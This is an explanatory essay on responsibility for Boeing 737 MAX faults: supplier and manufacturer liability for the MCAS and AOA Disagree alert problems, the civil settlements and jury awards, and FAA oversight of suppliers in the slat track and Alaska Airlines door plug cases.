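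### Why the alert still had to work

Elwell wrote to the committee in July 2019 that FAA safety rules did not require an AOA Disagree alert, but that once Boeing had included it in the approved design, "it was required to be installed and functional" on every MAX that Boeing produced. A type certificate approves a specific design. If a manufacturer could decide which certified features had to work, the regulator would no longer know what it had approved.

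Boeing's view that the alert was not important for safety could justify treating the repair as less urgent, but the aircraft still did not match their certificate. Hamilton admitted to the committee that the aircraft had not matched the specification.

The FAA nevertheless did not punish Boeing. In January 2022 its administrator, Steve Dickson, told Congress that Boeing's employees had followed an approved process and classed the fault as "non-safety", so the agency had taken no action against those who worked on its behalf. He added that Boeing had told the customers who bought the optional indicator. This is a strange defence, because the alert worked for those customers.

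DeFazio and Larsen (2022), who chaired the House committee and its aviation subcommittee, replied that Boeing had told nobody for more than a year and that the lack of enforcement could encourage manufacturers to ignore their approved designs. They had already said that they were objecting to the lack of accountability and did not regard the alert itself as a safety issue. They asked the Transportation Department's inspector general to examine the FAA's conduct, and the inspector general opened an audit that November (AIN, 2022).

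### Writing, accepting and leaving a fault

Suppose a pharmacy orders labels for a medicine that causes drowsiness, and the printer leaves off the warning. The previous batch had the wrong dose, so the pharmacist checks the dose, finds it correct and starts using the labels. The printer has made a mistake, and the pharmacist has made a separate one by overlooking the missing warning and accepting the labels. A month later the pharmacist notices the omission, decides that drowsiness is rarely dangerous, and chooses to keep using the labels until the next print run without telling any patients.

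Collins wrote the fault in the AOA Disagree alert, and Boeing accepted it. Both could plausibly say that they had made an honest mistake, because the fix did solve the problem Boeing had reported. Collins remained responsible for its error after Boeing accepted the work, since a supplier should not deliver faulty work in the hope that the customer will catch it. Boeing was also responsible for checking an aircraft that it was going to sell under its own name, even though the error was Collins's.

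From August 2017, Boeing knew about the fault and could no longer rely on that defence. It could still argue that the alert was unimportant, but that better justifies delaying the repair than keeping quiet about the fault. Sending the digest would have taken very little effort, and it would have let airlines correct their training or buy the indicator if they thought the alert was worth having. Collins had written the code, but that was irrelevant to the decision to keep quiet, so Boeing's statement blaming the delivered software was a poor answer to its critics.

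Collins also knew about the fault from August 2017, and in November Boeing confirmed the delay at one of the two companies' weekly meetings. Collins could reasonably expect Boeing to inform the airlines and the FAA, because Boeing held the type certificate and dealt with both, though perhaps Collins should have asked whether the airlines knew. Collins's silence would be much harder to excuse if it had known that Boeing was telling nobody, but the committee's staff reported no evidence that it knew.

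## Liability to victims when a supplier made the part

Under US law, a company that sells a defective product is generally liable for the deaths and injuries the defect causes, even if a supplier made the faulty part. The victims' families therefore did not have to work out which company had made which mistake. The supplier may be liable too, depending on what was wrong with the part and how involved it was in designing the whole product.

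State courts developed most of this law, and it varies by state. The American Law Institute, an organization of judges, lawyers and law professors, summarizes it in its Restatements, which courts often follow but do not have to. Where the states differ, Illinois is the most useful example, because a federal court in Chicago heard the families' claims over the Ethiopian crash.

### The seller of the finished product

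Someone who sues for negligence has to prove that the defendant was careless. Strict product liability, which most states adopted in the 1960s and 1970s, drops this requirement for defective products, so a seller who took every reasonable precaution can still have to pay. The victim still has to show that the product was defective when it left the seller and that the defect caused the harm. Judges' reasons for the change included that manufacturers can spread the cost of accidents across all their customers, and that an injured person has little chance of finding out what went wrong inside a factory.

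The rule would protect few people if a manufacturer could escape it by blaming a supplier, and courts rejected that defense early. In *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Company* (1964), a case about a new car whose brakes malfunctioned, the California Supreme Court held that the maker of a finished product is liable for its defects even if they came from a part it bought. In *Suvada v. White Motor Company* (1965), a case about a truck's brakes, the Illinois Supreme Court adopted strict liability and allowed claims against both the company that sold the truck and the supplier that made the brakes.

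Boeing was answerable for the whole aircraft, including Collins's software and Rosemount's sensors, but the families would still have had to prove a defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, as a cracked bottle does. It has a design defect if the design is unreasonably dangerous, and a missing warning can also make it defective. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Products Liability* (1998) bases its test for a design defect on whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. This makes "strict liability" a slightly misleading term, since asking whether a manufacturer should have chosen a safer design is close to asking whether it was careless. Illinois also lets juries consider whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

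A specification fault like the one in MCAS is a design defect. The AOA Disagree alert is harder to classify because its software departed from what Boeing intended, as in a manufacturing defect, but did so in the same way on every aircraft without the optional indicator, as in a design defect. The classification matters less for Boeing than for Collins, because Boeing would be liable for either kind of defect if the defect had contributed to the deaths.

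The families' strongest claim against Boeing was about the design of MCAS. They could have proposed an alternative in which the software compared both sensors and pushed the nose down only once, similar to Boeing's later repair. Federal rules of evidence generally stop plaintiffs from using a later repair as proof of a defect, but an expert witness could have described the same design without mentioning the repair. The families could also have argued that Boeing failed to warn pilots about MCAS. That claim was stronger for the Lion Air families, because Boeing had told airlines about the system before the Ethiopian crash.

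Boeing's best defense would have been that the pilots could have saved the aircraft, but that rarely excuses a manufacturer completely. Boeing should have expected some crews to react slowly or badly to an emergency its product had created, and KNKT and the NTSB both criticized its assumptions about how pilots would respond.

### The maker of the part

A supplier has a better chance of avoiding liability, because it may have made a good part that somebody else used badly. Under Section 5 of the 1998 Restatement, a supplier is liable if the part was defective and the defect caused the harm. It is also liable if it was substantially involved in integrating the part into the design of the finished product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm.

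Suppose a company makes a small electric motor for ceiling fans. A toy company buys the motor and puts it in a ride-on car, where it overheats and burns a child. The motor company is not liable if it simply sold a sound motor. It would be liable if faulty insulation in the motor caused the burn. It could also be liable for a sound motor if its engineers had helped the toy company design the car and recommended that motor for it.

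The rule makes sense because a part maker often has no control over what its customers build. If a motor company had to check the design of every toy, fan and pump containing its motors, it would repeat work that its customers can do better. But once its engineers help design a toy car, they know how the toy company will use the motor and can object.

In *Goldberg v. Kollsman Instrument Corporation* (1963), the family of a passenger killed in an airliner crash near LaGuardia Airport blamed a faulty altimeter. New York's highest court allowed a claim without proof of negligence against Lockheed, which had built the aircraft, but not against Kollsman, which had made the altimeter. The court thought a claim against the aircraft's manufacturer gave passengers enough protection. Courts now generally allow claims against the makers of defective parts, and section 5 reflects this.

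Rosemount's liability for the Ethiopian crash could have depended on why its sensor failed. If the NTSB is right that a bird probably broke the vane, the sensor was probably not defective, since a part does not have to survive every accident. If the Ethiopian bureau is right that the sensor had production defects, Rosemount could have been liable even if it had made the sensor carefully.

Rosemount had a stronger defense for the Lion Air crash, because the error in that plane's sensor most likely came from Xtra Aerospace's repair, and a manufacturer is not normally liable for a defect that somebody else introduces after the sale. A claim against Xtra would have rested mainly on the argument that it did the repair carelessly.

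Collins's position on MCAS is more difficult. A motor has uses apart from the toy car, so it can be judged separately. The MCAS code's only use was to move the tail of one aircraft, so it is hard to say whether the code was sound and only its integration was dangerous. The Institute's commentary on section 5 supports arguments on both sides. A supplier may substantially participate in the integration if the manufacturer invites it to design a component specifically for the finished product, but a supplier that merely designs the component to the buyer's specification does not.

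Boeing made the dangerous choices, so Collins would probably have won this argument on the public evidence. A plaintiff's lawyer would have wanted to know whether the safety analysis Collins documented in December 2016 showed that its engineers had helped with the integration.

The AOA Disagree alert is a better example of a part that was defective in itself, because Collins's software left out something Boeing required. Boeing's mistake in accepting the software would not normally excuse Collins. But the families would have had to show that the missing alert helped cause the deaths, and the evidence for that is fairly weak for the Ethiopian flight.

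### Following the customer's design

Collins could also have raised a defense for contractors who build what the customer orders. The Illinois Supreme Court applied it in *Hunt v. Blasius* (1978), after a car hit a highway sign whose post did not break away on impact. The contractors had installed the post to the state's specification. The court held that a contractor who carefully follows a customer's specification may rely on it unless it is so obviously dangerous that no competent contractor would follow it.

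A contractor's legal duty to object to a requirement is narrower than good practice would suggest. Under *Hunt*, a contractor who keeps quiet about a requirement that merely looks odd is not liable, because the danger has to be obvious. An obvious danger would have been hard to show for the single sensor, because Boeing's Major rating allowed it, or for the larger limit, because Collins may have known too little about the aircraft to judge it. Collins would have had a good defense unless the families could find evidence that its engineers had recognized the danger.

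Some states, including New Jersey, have refused the defense in strict liability cases, reasoning that a manufacturer's liability depends on the product's condition, not on its reasons for making it that way. The defense would not have helped Collins with the AOA Disagree alert, because the software did not follow the customer's instructions. It would have been of little use to Rosemount if the problem was poor production, because a badly made sensor would not meet the customer's specifications.

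Boeing had no customer to blame for the design, since the airlines did not specify MCAS.

### Hiring an independent contractor

Outside product liability, hiring another firm often shifts liability to that firm. Suppose a family hires a moving company, and its driver carelessly hits a cyclist on the way to the new house. The cyclist can sue the driver and the moving company, but normally not the family, because the moving company is an independent contractor, meaning it decides how to do the work.

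Boeing could not have avoided liability for MCAS by arguing that Collins was an independent contractor, because the harm came from Boeing's own specification. Similarly, a family that told its moving company's driver to ignore the traffic lights could not blame the company alone for the accident. The argument also fails against a strict liability claim, because Boeing is liable as the seller of the aircraft, whoever did the work.

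There is also an exception for non-delegable duties. Someone with a non-delegable duty can hire another person to do the work but remains liable if it is done badly. In *Maloney v. Rath* (1968), a driver's brakes failed about three months after a mechanic had overhauled them badly, and her car hit another. Although she had not been careless, the California Supreme Court held her liable because state law required her to keep her brakes in working order and she could not pass that duty to the mechanic. She could then try to recover the money from the mechanic.

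Courts have found non-delegable duties in several situations, including inherently dangerous work and safety measures required by law or regulation. A manufacturer's duty to meet the federal safety standards for airliners seems a good candidate, though a court would rarely need to decide this in a passenger's case, because strict liability leads to the same result. The doctrine would matter more if the families could have sued only for negligence. Boeing might then have argued that it had hired a competent specialist and had no reason to suspect a fault in the alert, and a non-delegable duty would have defeated that defense.

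A non-delegable duty makes the hiring company liable in addition to the contractor, so it would not have protected Collins or Rosemount from claims over their own mistakes. Either supplier could have had non-delegable duties of its own if it had passed work down to smaller firms.

### When several companies are liable

Two companies can both be liable for the same death, and it makes little sense to divide that harm between them. Under the traditional rule of joint and several liability, the victim's family can collect the full damages from either company, but cannot collect them twice. If one company has gone bankrupt, the other must cover its share.

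Critics object that the rule could make a company with a very small share of the fault pay everything, and many states have limited it. In Illinois, a defendant less than 25 percent at fault generally owes only its own share, except that any liable defendant can be required to pay all of the medical expenses. A defendant at 25 percent or more can owe the full amount.

Boeing would almost certainly have been above that threshold. Collins might well have been below it, as might Rosemount if its sensor was sound. The families could therefore have collected everything from Boeing, but perhaps only a part from each supplier. Boeing was a large company with insurance, and a judgment against Collins would not have increased the total, so most families had little to lose by dropping the suppliers once Boeing had accepted liability.

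The suppliers would have mattered much more if Boeing had been insolvent. A family that could recover nothing from Boeing but had a claim against a solvent supplier for a 10 percent share would have had an obvious reason to argue about who wrote what.

### What Boeing admitted in 2021

Families filed more than 140 civil claims over the Ethiopian crash, according to Transnational Dispute Management's *Ethiopian Insurance Corporation v Boeing Company* (2026), a court petition in a later dispute. The family of Samya Stumo, who died in the crash, sued Boeing, Ethiopian Airlines and Rosemount in 2019, in a complaint Justia published as *Stumo et al v. The Boeing Company et al*. Other complaints named Rockwell Collins.

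On 10 November 2021, Boeing and all but two of the families asked the court to approve a stipulation, a binding agreement about how the cases would proceed. Boeing admitted that it had "produced an airplane that had an unsafe condition" and that this was a proximate cause of the families' losses, meaning a cause direct enough to create legal liability. According to FlightGlobal, Boeing also said it did not blame "any other person or entity", and it agreed not to attribute fault to the pilots.

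Judge Jorge Alonso of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois approved the agreement five days later in the *Agreed Order on Joint Motion to Approve Stipulation* (2021). Boeing became liable for all the compensatory damages that the signing families could prove under Illinois law, and any trial would deal only with the amount. The order ended discovery on liability, so neither side could demand more documents or question more witnesses on that issue. It also dismissed the signing families' claims against Rosemount and Rockwell Collins with prejudice, so they could not bring them again.

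The agreement let families have their damages decided in Illinois wherever they lived, when Boeing might otherwise have tried to send many of their cases to countries where awards are much lower. In return, the families gave up punitive damages, which punish a defendant on top of compensating the victim. Consumer advocate Ralph Nader, Stumo's great-uncle, criticized this in the report that AviationPros carried. He argued that Boeing's insurers would pay the compensatory damages, whereas Boeing would have had to pay punitive damages itself. His criticism is reasonable if the purpose of a lawsuit is to change how a company behaves, but a family that mainly wanted secure compensation had good reason to accept the agreement.

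Boeing admitted less than the families had alleged. It admitted that the aircraft had an unsafe condition, which is roughly what a strict product liability claim requires, but left open whether anyone had been careless. It did not say that the specification for MCAS had been negligent or explain why the unsafe condition existed.

Boeing agreed not to blame the two suppliers, and the judge dismissed the claims because the parties had asked for it. AviationPros described Boeing as having exonerated the suppliers, which is too strong because no court heard evidence about whether Collins should have questioned the single sensor or whether Rosemount had made the sensor badly. Because discovery on liability ended, the signing families also lost their best chance to question Collins's engineers under oath about the 2016 safety analysis. The dismissal is not evidence that the suppliers were at fault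 either, since plaintiffs may drop a claim when they no longer need it.

In the one contested ruling, in March 2025, Judge Alonso dismissed a family's claims against two of Boeing's suppliers and two of its former chief executives, Dennis Muilenburg and David Calhoun (Bloomberg Law, *Former Boeing CEOs Dodge Negligence Claims Over 737 Max Crash*, 2025). He found that the family had not adequately alleged that either executive knew about or took part in the company's alleged negligence. He was ruling on a motion to dismiss, in which a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a claim, so again no one weighed the evidence about the suppliers' work.

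This appears to be the ruling that the Stumo family's lawyers intend to appeal. The Stumos were one of the two families that did not sign the stipulation, and Michigan Public's *Jury orders Boeing to pay $49.5 million* (2026) reported that their lawyers wanted to pursue punitive damages against the executives and suppliers. If the lawyers succeed, a court could still examine what the suppliers did.

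### The jury awards

Nearly all the families settled with Boeing on confidential terms. Three cases over the Ethiopian crash have ended in a jury verdict, and in each the jury decided only how much Boeing should pay.

The first verdict came in November 2025, when a jury awarded $28.45 million to the family of Shikha Garg, who worked for the United Nations on environmental issues, according to Yamat's *Jury awards $49.5 million to family of 24-year-old who died* (2026). The two sides had agreed to add 26 percent in prejudgment interest, which brought the total to about $35.8 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Crash Victim's Estate Awarded $28 Million by Chicago Jury* (2025). Another case settled in January 2026, just after the lawyers picked a jury.

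The Stumo trial began on 4 May 2026, and the jury awarded $49.5 million nine days later. It gave $21 million for what Stumo went through on the flight, $16.5 million for her family's loss of her companionship and $12 million for their grief. Boeing's lawyer, Dan Webb, told the court that the family should receive substantial compensation and that the two sides disagreed only about the amount, according to La Télé's *Crash d'un 737 MAX* (2026).

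In August 2026 a third jury awarded $29 million to the family of Michael Ryan, an Irish engineer with the UN World Food Programme, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim's family* (2026). His widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, whose name is on the Fifth Circuit's ruling about the criminal charge, had wanted a jury verdict instead of a settlement. Finn's *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that at the trial she heard Boeing accept "100% responsibility" in open court for the first time. La Télé reported that two claims over the Ethiopian crash would remain open after the Ryan trial.

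The three awards come to almost $107 million before interest. The larger Stumo award does not show that her jury thought worse of Boeing, because the stipulation and Boeing's admission had taken fault out of the trials. The jurors were valuing suffering and grief, and people can reasonably put very different figures on these. Which state's law applies also matters. Two months before the Stumo trial, Judge Alonso chose Illinois law over Massachusetts law for a case nearing trial, which allowed the plaintiffs to seek more, as Wood reported in *Ill. Judge Won't Apply Mass. Law To Ethiopian Air Case* (2026).

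The Lion Air families sued more companies. The docket for *Terrence Buehler v. Boeing Company, et al* (2023), published by Justia, lists Boeing, Rockwell Collins, Rosemount and Xtra. The Lion Air aircraft crashed at sea, and in 2024 a federal appeals court decided that the Death on the High Seas Act, a 1920 federal law, gave the families no right to a jury. No jury valued a Lion Air claim, and the last one settled in February 2026, so no court has decided how much of that crash was Xtra's fault either.

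### Who finally bears the loss

A company that has paid a victim may be able to recover some of the money from another company that was also liable, such as a supplier that never faced the victim in court. Through contribution, it recovers a share based on the other company's fault. Through indemnity, it recovers a sum that the other company promised in a contract.

Suppose a jury awards a family $30 million, and finds an integrator 80 percent at fault and its supplier 20 percent. The figures are imaginary, and no court has assigned a percentage to any supplier on the 737 MAX. The family collects the full $30 million from the integrator, which then turns to the supplier:

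| Integrator's right against the supplier | Family receives | Integrator recovers | Integrator's final loss | Supplier's final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution according to fault | $30 million | $6 million | $24 million | $6 million |
| Full contractual indemnity | $30 million | $30 million | $0 | $30 million |
| No right of recovery | $30 million | $0 | $30 million | $0 |

The family receives the same amount whichever right the integrator has, but that right determines how the two companies split the loss, so they usually negotiate over it before anyone writes any code. Few suppliers would agree to a full indemnity, since one accident could cost them far more than they earned from the contract. They might agree to one with a limit. If the limit were $10 million, the integrator in the example would recover $10 million and bear the other $20 million. The integrator also can't recover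 more than the supplier or its insurer can pay.

An integrator can also indemnify its supplier. A supplier that builds to the integrator's specification might ask the integrator to cover any claims that result from that specification, and in return promise to pay for its own departures from it. Under a contract like that, Boeing would have borne the loss from MCAS, except that Collins would have had to pay for any loss that its faulty alert caused.

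Boeing could have struggled to claim contribution from its suppliers over the Ethiopian crash. In Illinois, a company that settles can seek contribution from another only if its settlement also ends the other company's liability to the victim. Boeing may have met this condition, because the signing families' claims against the suppliers had ended for good. But a contribution claim depends on the other company's fault, and Boeing had told the court that it blamed nobody else. That promise applied only to the families' cases, so it might not have stopped a claim under a supply contract, particularly one that did not depend on fault.

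Boeing is also trying to recover money from the insurers of Ethiopian Airlines. In February 2026 it began an arbitration, a private proceeding in place of a court case, in which it claims more than $1 billion under the airline's liability policy. Its opponents include the Ethiopian Insurance Corporation and Chubb European Group, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers). In a petition published by Transnational Dispute Management, they argue that the policy does not cover Boeing's liability for the crash and that, even if it did, its exclusions for breaches of air navigation regulations and for criminal or illegal activities would apply. They also point to Boeing's admissions in the civil and criminal cases.

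Boeing's 2021 promise does not obviously defeat its claim, because a company can accept that it is liable to the victims and still say that somebody insured it against that liability. It is less clear how the claim could be so large. Carrier Management (2019) reported that the airline's policy had a limit of $330 million, including $55 million toward replacing the aircraft, but its source was unnamed and the account may have been wrong or incomplete.

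Each side has appointed an arbitrator, but the two arbitrators could not agree on an umpire, the third member of the panel. The insurers prefer someone with long experience of insurance disputes. In June 2026 Boeing asked a federal court in Washington to appoint a former federal judge, according to Patti's *Boeing Wants Ex-Judge To Be Umpire In Crash Coverage Row* (2026).

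## The manufacturer's duty to oversee its suppliers

A manufacturer also has a duty to control its own factory and its suppliers, which the FAA can enforce with fines. Boeing's disputes with the families and the insurers arose because people had died, but the FAA can fine a manufacturer for fitting the wrong part even if the aircraft never has an accident. The fines go to the US Treasury, so they don't compensate anyone.

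### What the rules require

Boeing holds a type certificate for the 737 and a production certificate, which allows it to build the aircraft. The FAA grants production certificates to companies with an acceptable quality system, meaning the procedures, inspections and records meant to keep faulty parts off finished aircraft.

The rules are in Part 21 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, published in the eCFR as *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*. Section 21.137 requires the certificate holder's quality system to include procedures to ensure that "each supplier-provided product, article, or service" meets the holder's requirements. The system must also give suppliers a way to report parts they find to be faulty after shipping them. Section 21.146 requires the holder to ensure that every finished aircraft it presents for approval "conforms to its approved design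 and is in a condition for safe operation".

Under these rules, a supplier is anyone who provides a part or service "at any tier in the supply chain", so Boeing has to answer for the work of companies it may never have dealt with. Boeing can let suppliers make decisions on its behalf, but it must be ready to tell the FAA which decisions it has handed over. The FAA may also inspect the suppliers' factories.

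In return, a production certificate makes aircraft much easier to deliver. Each new aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, and a manufacturer with a production certificate can obtain one "without further showing", although the FAA may still inspect the aircraft. The FAA cannot examine every part, so it relies on the manufacturer to have done so.

The duty to build each aircraft to the approved design would not have prevented the MCAS crashes, because the aircraft that crashed had the MCAS that the FAA had certified. The missing AOA Disagree alert did breach that duty. Mistakes in the design itself have to be caught earlier, when the manufacturer applies for the type certificate and shows that the aircraft meets the safety rules, including separate standards for software. The FAA relies heavily on the manufacturer at that stage too.

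### Boeing employees who check for the FAA

Boeing's authorized representatives review designs and test results for the FAA, but Boeing pays them. They work in a unit that the company runs under a system called Organization Designation Authorization. At the time of the MAX crashes, the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised it had a few dozen staff.

This arrangement makes sense because the FAA has too few engineers to check everything, and the people who best understand a new flight control system usually work for the company developing it. But a representative who refuses to approve something may delay a project that is very important to their employer. According to the House committee's staff, 39 percent of the representatives who responded to a 2016 Boeing survey said they had perceived undue pressure.

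The staff also reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. Some of Boeing's representatives knew about this, but the company did not tell the FAA. Boeing later assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds.

Pressure was only part of the problem. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently, partly because Boeing had spread its description of the system across many documents. A representative who saw only one piece of the system could have missed the danger even without fearing their manager.

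### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. Boeing had chosen its own representatives, but the FAA must now approve each new one. Managers may not interfere with the representatives' work. The FAA must also review a manufacturer's assumptions about pilots before delegating approval of a critical design feature. Manufacturers must tell the agency about any system that, like MCAS, can act on the flight controls without a command from the crew.

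The FAA began approving new representatives in 2022. A panel of outside experts, also required by the Act, reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized its unit in ways that reduced opportunities for interference. But it warned that managers could still retaliate against representatives, for instance through decisions about pay. Later that year Congress passed a wider aviation law that renewed parts of the Act and included a section on training representatives.

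The Act's requirement for safety management systems has taken the longest to put into effect. A safety management system is a formal method of looking for hazards, deciding what to do about them and checking that the fix worked. The FAA issued its rule in April 2024 and gave most manufacturers, including Boeing, three years to comply. Boeing's deadline is therefore in 2027, more than six years after Congress passed the Act.

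Boeing promised the FAA a safety management system in a 2015 settlement and had been running a voluntary one since 2021. The system still had not fully reached the 737 factory by January 2024, when a panel blew out of a new 737 MAX in flight. Investigators later interviewed 15 production workers and managers, including some contractors, and none could explain what a safety management system was, according to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025).

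After the crashes, the FAA began issuing the airworthiness certificate for every new MAX itself, and it did not let Boeing resume issuing some of them until September 2025. The Act did not require this, but the policy may have done more than the Act to get FAA inspectors to examine finished aircraft.

### The slat tracks

While investigators were still working on the Lion Air crash, Boeing was delivering 737s that might have had weak parts in their wings. Slats are panels that slide out from the front of a wing to give extra lift at low speed, and slat tracks guide them. FlightGlobal reported that Kencoa Aerospace, a company in Georgia, provided the tracks. Southwest United Industries, a third-tier supplier, plated them with cadmium and titanium. Plating can let hydrogen into metal and make it brittle, so that it cracks under a load it should bear.

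The FAA (2019) alleged that Southwest United shipped the tracks to Spirit AeroSystems, which built the 737's fuselage, and that Spirit delivered them to Boeing. On 6 July 2018, after shipping the parts, Southwest United told Kencoa that a batch had failed a quality test. Kencoa took four weeks to tell Spirit. Spirit took more than five weeks to tell Boeing, and then proposed that Boeing accept the parts as they were. Boeing refused on 9 October and told Spirit to submit a formal notice of the defect, which Spirit did not file until the following February.

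Boeing's refusal should have kept the tracks off any more aircraft. But the FAA alleged that Boeing then certified 250 more potentially affected 737s, compared with 61 in the weeks before it refused. The FAA (2020) said 165 of the 250 were MAXs. Some of these aircraft may not have had a weak track, but it was hard to tell which did because Southwest United had not put a protective coating over the identification marks, and some became unreadable.

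The FAA proposed a penalty of about $3.9 million for the older 737s in December 2019 and another of about $5.4 million for the MAXs a month later. Together they came to almost $30,000 per aircraft, while a new 737 sells for tens of millions of dollars. The penalties were close to the legal maximum of about $30,000 per defective aircraft, according to AviationPros' *Boeing will Pay FAA at Least $17 Million Over 737 Production Mistakes* (2021).

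Boeing settled both cases in May 2021, along with a larger one about sensors. Equipment that Boeing had installed on 759 aircraft contained sensors that the FAA had not approved for it, according to the FAA's *Boeing to Pay at Least $17 Million to Settle Enforcement Cases* (2021). The total penalty was about $27.2 million, of which the slat tracks accounted for about $8.3 million. Boeing agreed to pay $17 million within 30 days. The FAA deferred the rest and could collect it only if Boeing failed to complete a list of corrections on time.

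Several of the corrections concerned suppliers. The FAA's *Boeing Settlement Agreement* (2021) required Boeing to review its use of parts "shipped at risk", meaning parts that leave a supplier before passing a required test. Boeing had to keep most such parts off aircraft until it had confirmed they were sound. The same controls applied to parts from Boeing's own Fabrication Division.

### Why the FAA fined Boeing and not its suppliers

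The FAA named only Boeing for a penalty over the slat tracks, and no other company was in the settlement. This can look unfair, since Southwest United had plated the tracks and the other two suppliers had been slow to pass on its warning.

The FAA alleged that Boeing had failed to make its suppliers follow Boeing's quality system and had presented aircraft for approval after deciding that the tracks were unusable. It was not penalizing Boeing for the bad plating itself. Only Boeing could have done the second, because only Boeing was presenting the aircraft. Southwest United held no certificate for the 737, so it had no duty to ensure that each one matched its approved design.

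A supplier that holds its own FAA approval can have duties of its own, so the FAA could act directly against Xtra Aerospace after the Lion Air crash by revoking its repair certificate. A company that simply makes parts for Boeing answers mainly to Boeing, which can reject its work, demand changes, or switch suppliers.

The FAA's inspections of suppliers also check the manufacturer's oversight. In the year to September 2023, the agency carried out 16 supplier control audits at Spirit's facilities to find out how well Boeing controlled Spirit. It documented 27 alleged problems, and Boeing drew up the plans to correct them. The NTSB pointed out that these audits "are not audits of the supplier itself".

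### The door plug

On 5 January 2024, an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 had just climbed past 14,800 feet after leaving Portland, Oregon, when a door plug blew out of its left side. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening where some airlines need an extra emergency exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely. The NTSB concluded that the four bolts meant to stop the plug from sliding upward were all missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, about three months before the accident.

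Spirit had designed the plug and installed it in the fuselage with the bolts in place. But five rivets next to the plug, fitted by Quik Tek, one of Spirit's suppliers, were faulty. Boeing found them on 1 September 2023, soon after the fuselage reached its factory in Renton, Washington, and asked Spirit's staff there to replace them.

On 6 September a mechanic working for Spirit recorded the job as done. A Boeing inspector found that the rivets were "just painted over". Spirit later explained that the mechanic had confused the aircraft with another. Two days later Spirit declared the damage acceptable, but Boeing insisted on new rivets.

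Up to this point, Boeing was overseeing its supplier well. Boeing then made the serious mistake in its own work. Spirit's mechanics needed the plug open to reach the rivets, and Boeing allowed only its own employees to open it. Somebody opened it on 18 September without creating the removal record that Boeing's procedures required, which would have listed the steps for putting everything back and called for an inspection. The one worker experienced in opening door plugs was on leave that day and the next.

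The following evening, when nobody from the door team was on duty, somebody closed the plug without the bolts. An inspector signed off the related work on 20 September after checking that the paperwork was complete, without looking at the aircraft. No one the investigators interviewed said they knew who had opened or closed the plug.

The NTSB traced these errors to how Boeing ran the factory. The instructions for removing parts were more than 50 pages long, and even Boeing executives described them as complex. Boeing had revised them 11 times in ten years without solving the problem. It trained the door team informally and mostly on routine jobs, and the team rarely had to open a plug. Boeing had also lost many experienced workers after the MAX crashes and the pandemic.

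In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, listed the FAA's ineffective oversight as a contributing factor, and did not mention Spirit. The faulty rivets were still a cause in the ordinary sense, because nobody would have opened the plug without them. But an aircraft factory has to be able to repair a bad rivet and reinstall the bolts afterward.

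The FAA's oversight was also poor. In the year to September 2023, its audits at Renton documented 68 alleged violations. None specifically mentioned the instructions for removing parts, although inspectors knew that those instructions had a history of problems. Boeing's voluntary safety management system was inadequate and had no formal FAA oversight, according to the NTSB's *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* (2025).

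In September 2025 the FAA (2025) proposed fines of about $3.1 million against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The agency had found hundreds of quality-system violations at Boeing's factory in Renton and Spirit's in Wichita, Kansas, but it proposed to fine only Boeing. It also found that a Boeing employee had pressured an authorized representative to approve a MAX that the representative had decided did not comply, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. Congress had tried to stop this kind of pressure almost five years before the FAA proposed the fines.

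The fines will not compensate the passengers, who have had to sue. Law360's *Boeing 737 Max Door Plug Suits Get Special Discovery Judge* reports that more than a dozen of their lawsuits are before a court in Washington state. Shareholders have brought a separate case.

Boeing also bought Spirit, which had been part of Boeing until 2005. The companies agreed on a price of about $4.7 billion in shares in 2024 and completed the deal in December 2025, while Airbus took over the parts of Spirit that mainly supplied Airbus aircraft. Boeing now directly controls the people who build its fuselages, but its legal duty has hardly changed, since it already had to ensure that Spirit's work was sound. Owning Spirit should make it easier to catch bad rivets, but it does not solve the problem of the missing bolts, which arose among Boeing's own employees.

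### Should the duty rest mainly on one company?

The best argument for placing the duty on the integrator is that only the integrator sees the whole aircraft. Southwest United could not have known which wings its tracks would end up in. Spirit's staff at Renton had no access to the system where Boeing's employees discussed the rivet repair, so they could not easily have checked whether Boeing had arranged for somebody to close the plug. Spirit was also willing to accept the weak slat tracks and the damaged rivets, and Boeing overruled it both times.

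The arrangement also suits a regulator with limited staff. When the Alaska aircraft was in production, the FAA had 23 inspectors and 11 engineers overseeing Boeing, and only five of the inspectors were assigned to the 737. They could not have supervised every company that made a part for it. If the FAA had divided the duty among those companies, each might have assumed that another was doing the checking.

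One objection is that the integrator may not know enough to check its suppliers' work. Boeing could not have seen hydrogen in a slat track, and the warning came up the supply chain from the company that did the plating. Boeing also accepted Collins's faulty change to the AOA Disagree alert. An integrator that leaves a whole subject to a specialist may gradually lose the people who could have spotted the specialist's mistakes.

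A manufacturer's inability to judge a supplier's work is not a reason to hold it less responsible. Boeing chooses which work to send out, so it can keep enough experts to judge the results or pay an independent laboratory to test them. If a company cannot tell whether a part is safe and cannot find anyone else who can, it should not put the part on an airliner.

The other objection is that suppliers may grow careless if somebody else pays the fines. There is plenty of evidence that they have been careless, including the painted rivets and Spirit's four-month delay in filing a notice about the slat tracks. In 2023 Spirit began a quality improvement plan after delivering fuselages with defects it had not detected. But this does not show that the lack of fines made them careless. A supplier that sends out bad work can lose its customer, which should worry it more than a fine of the size Boeing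 paid.

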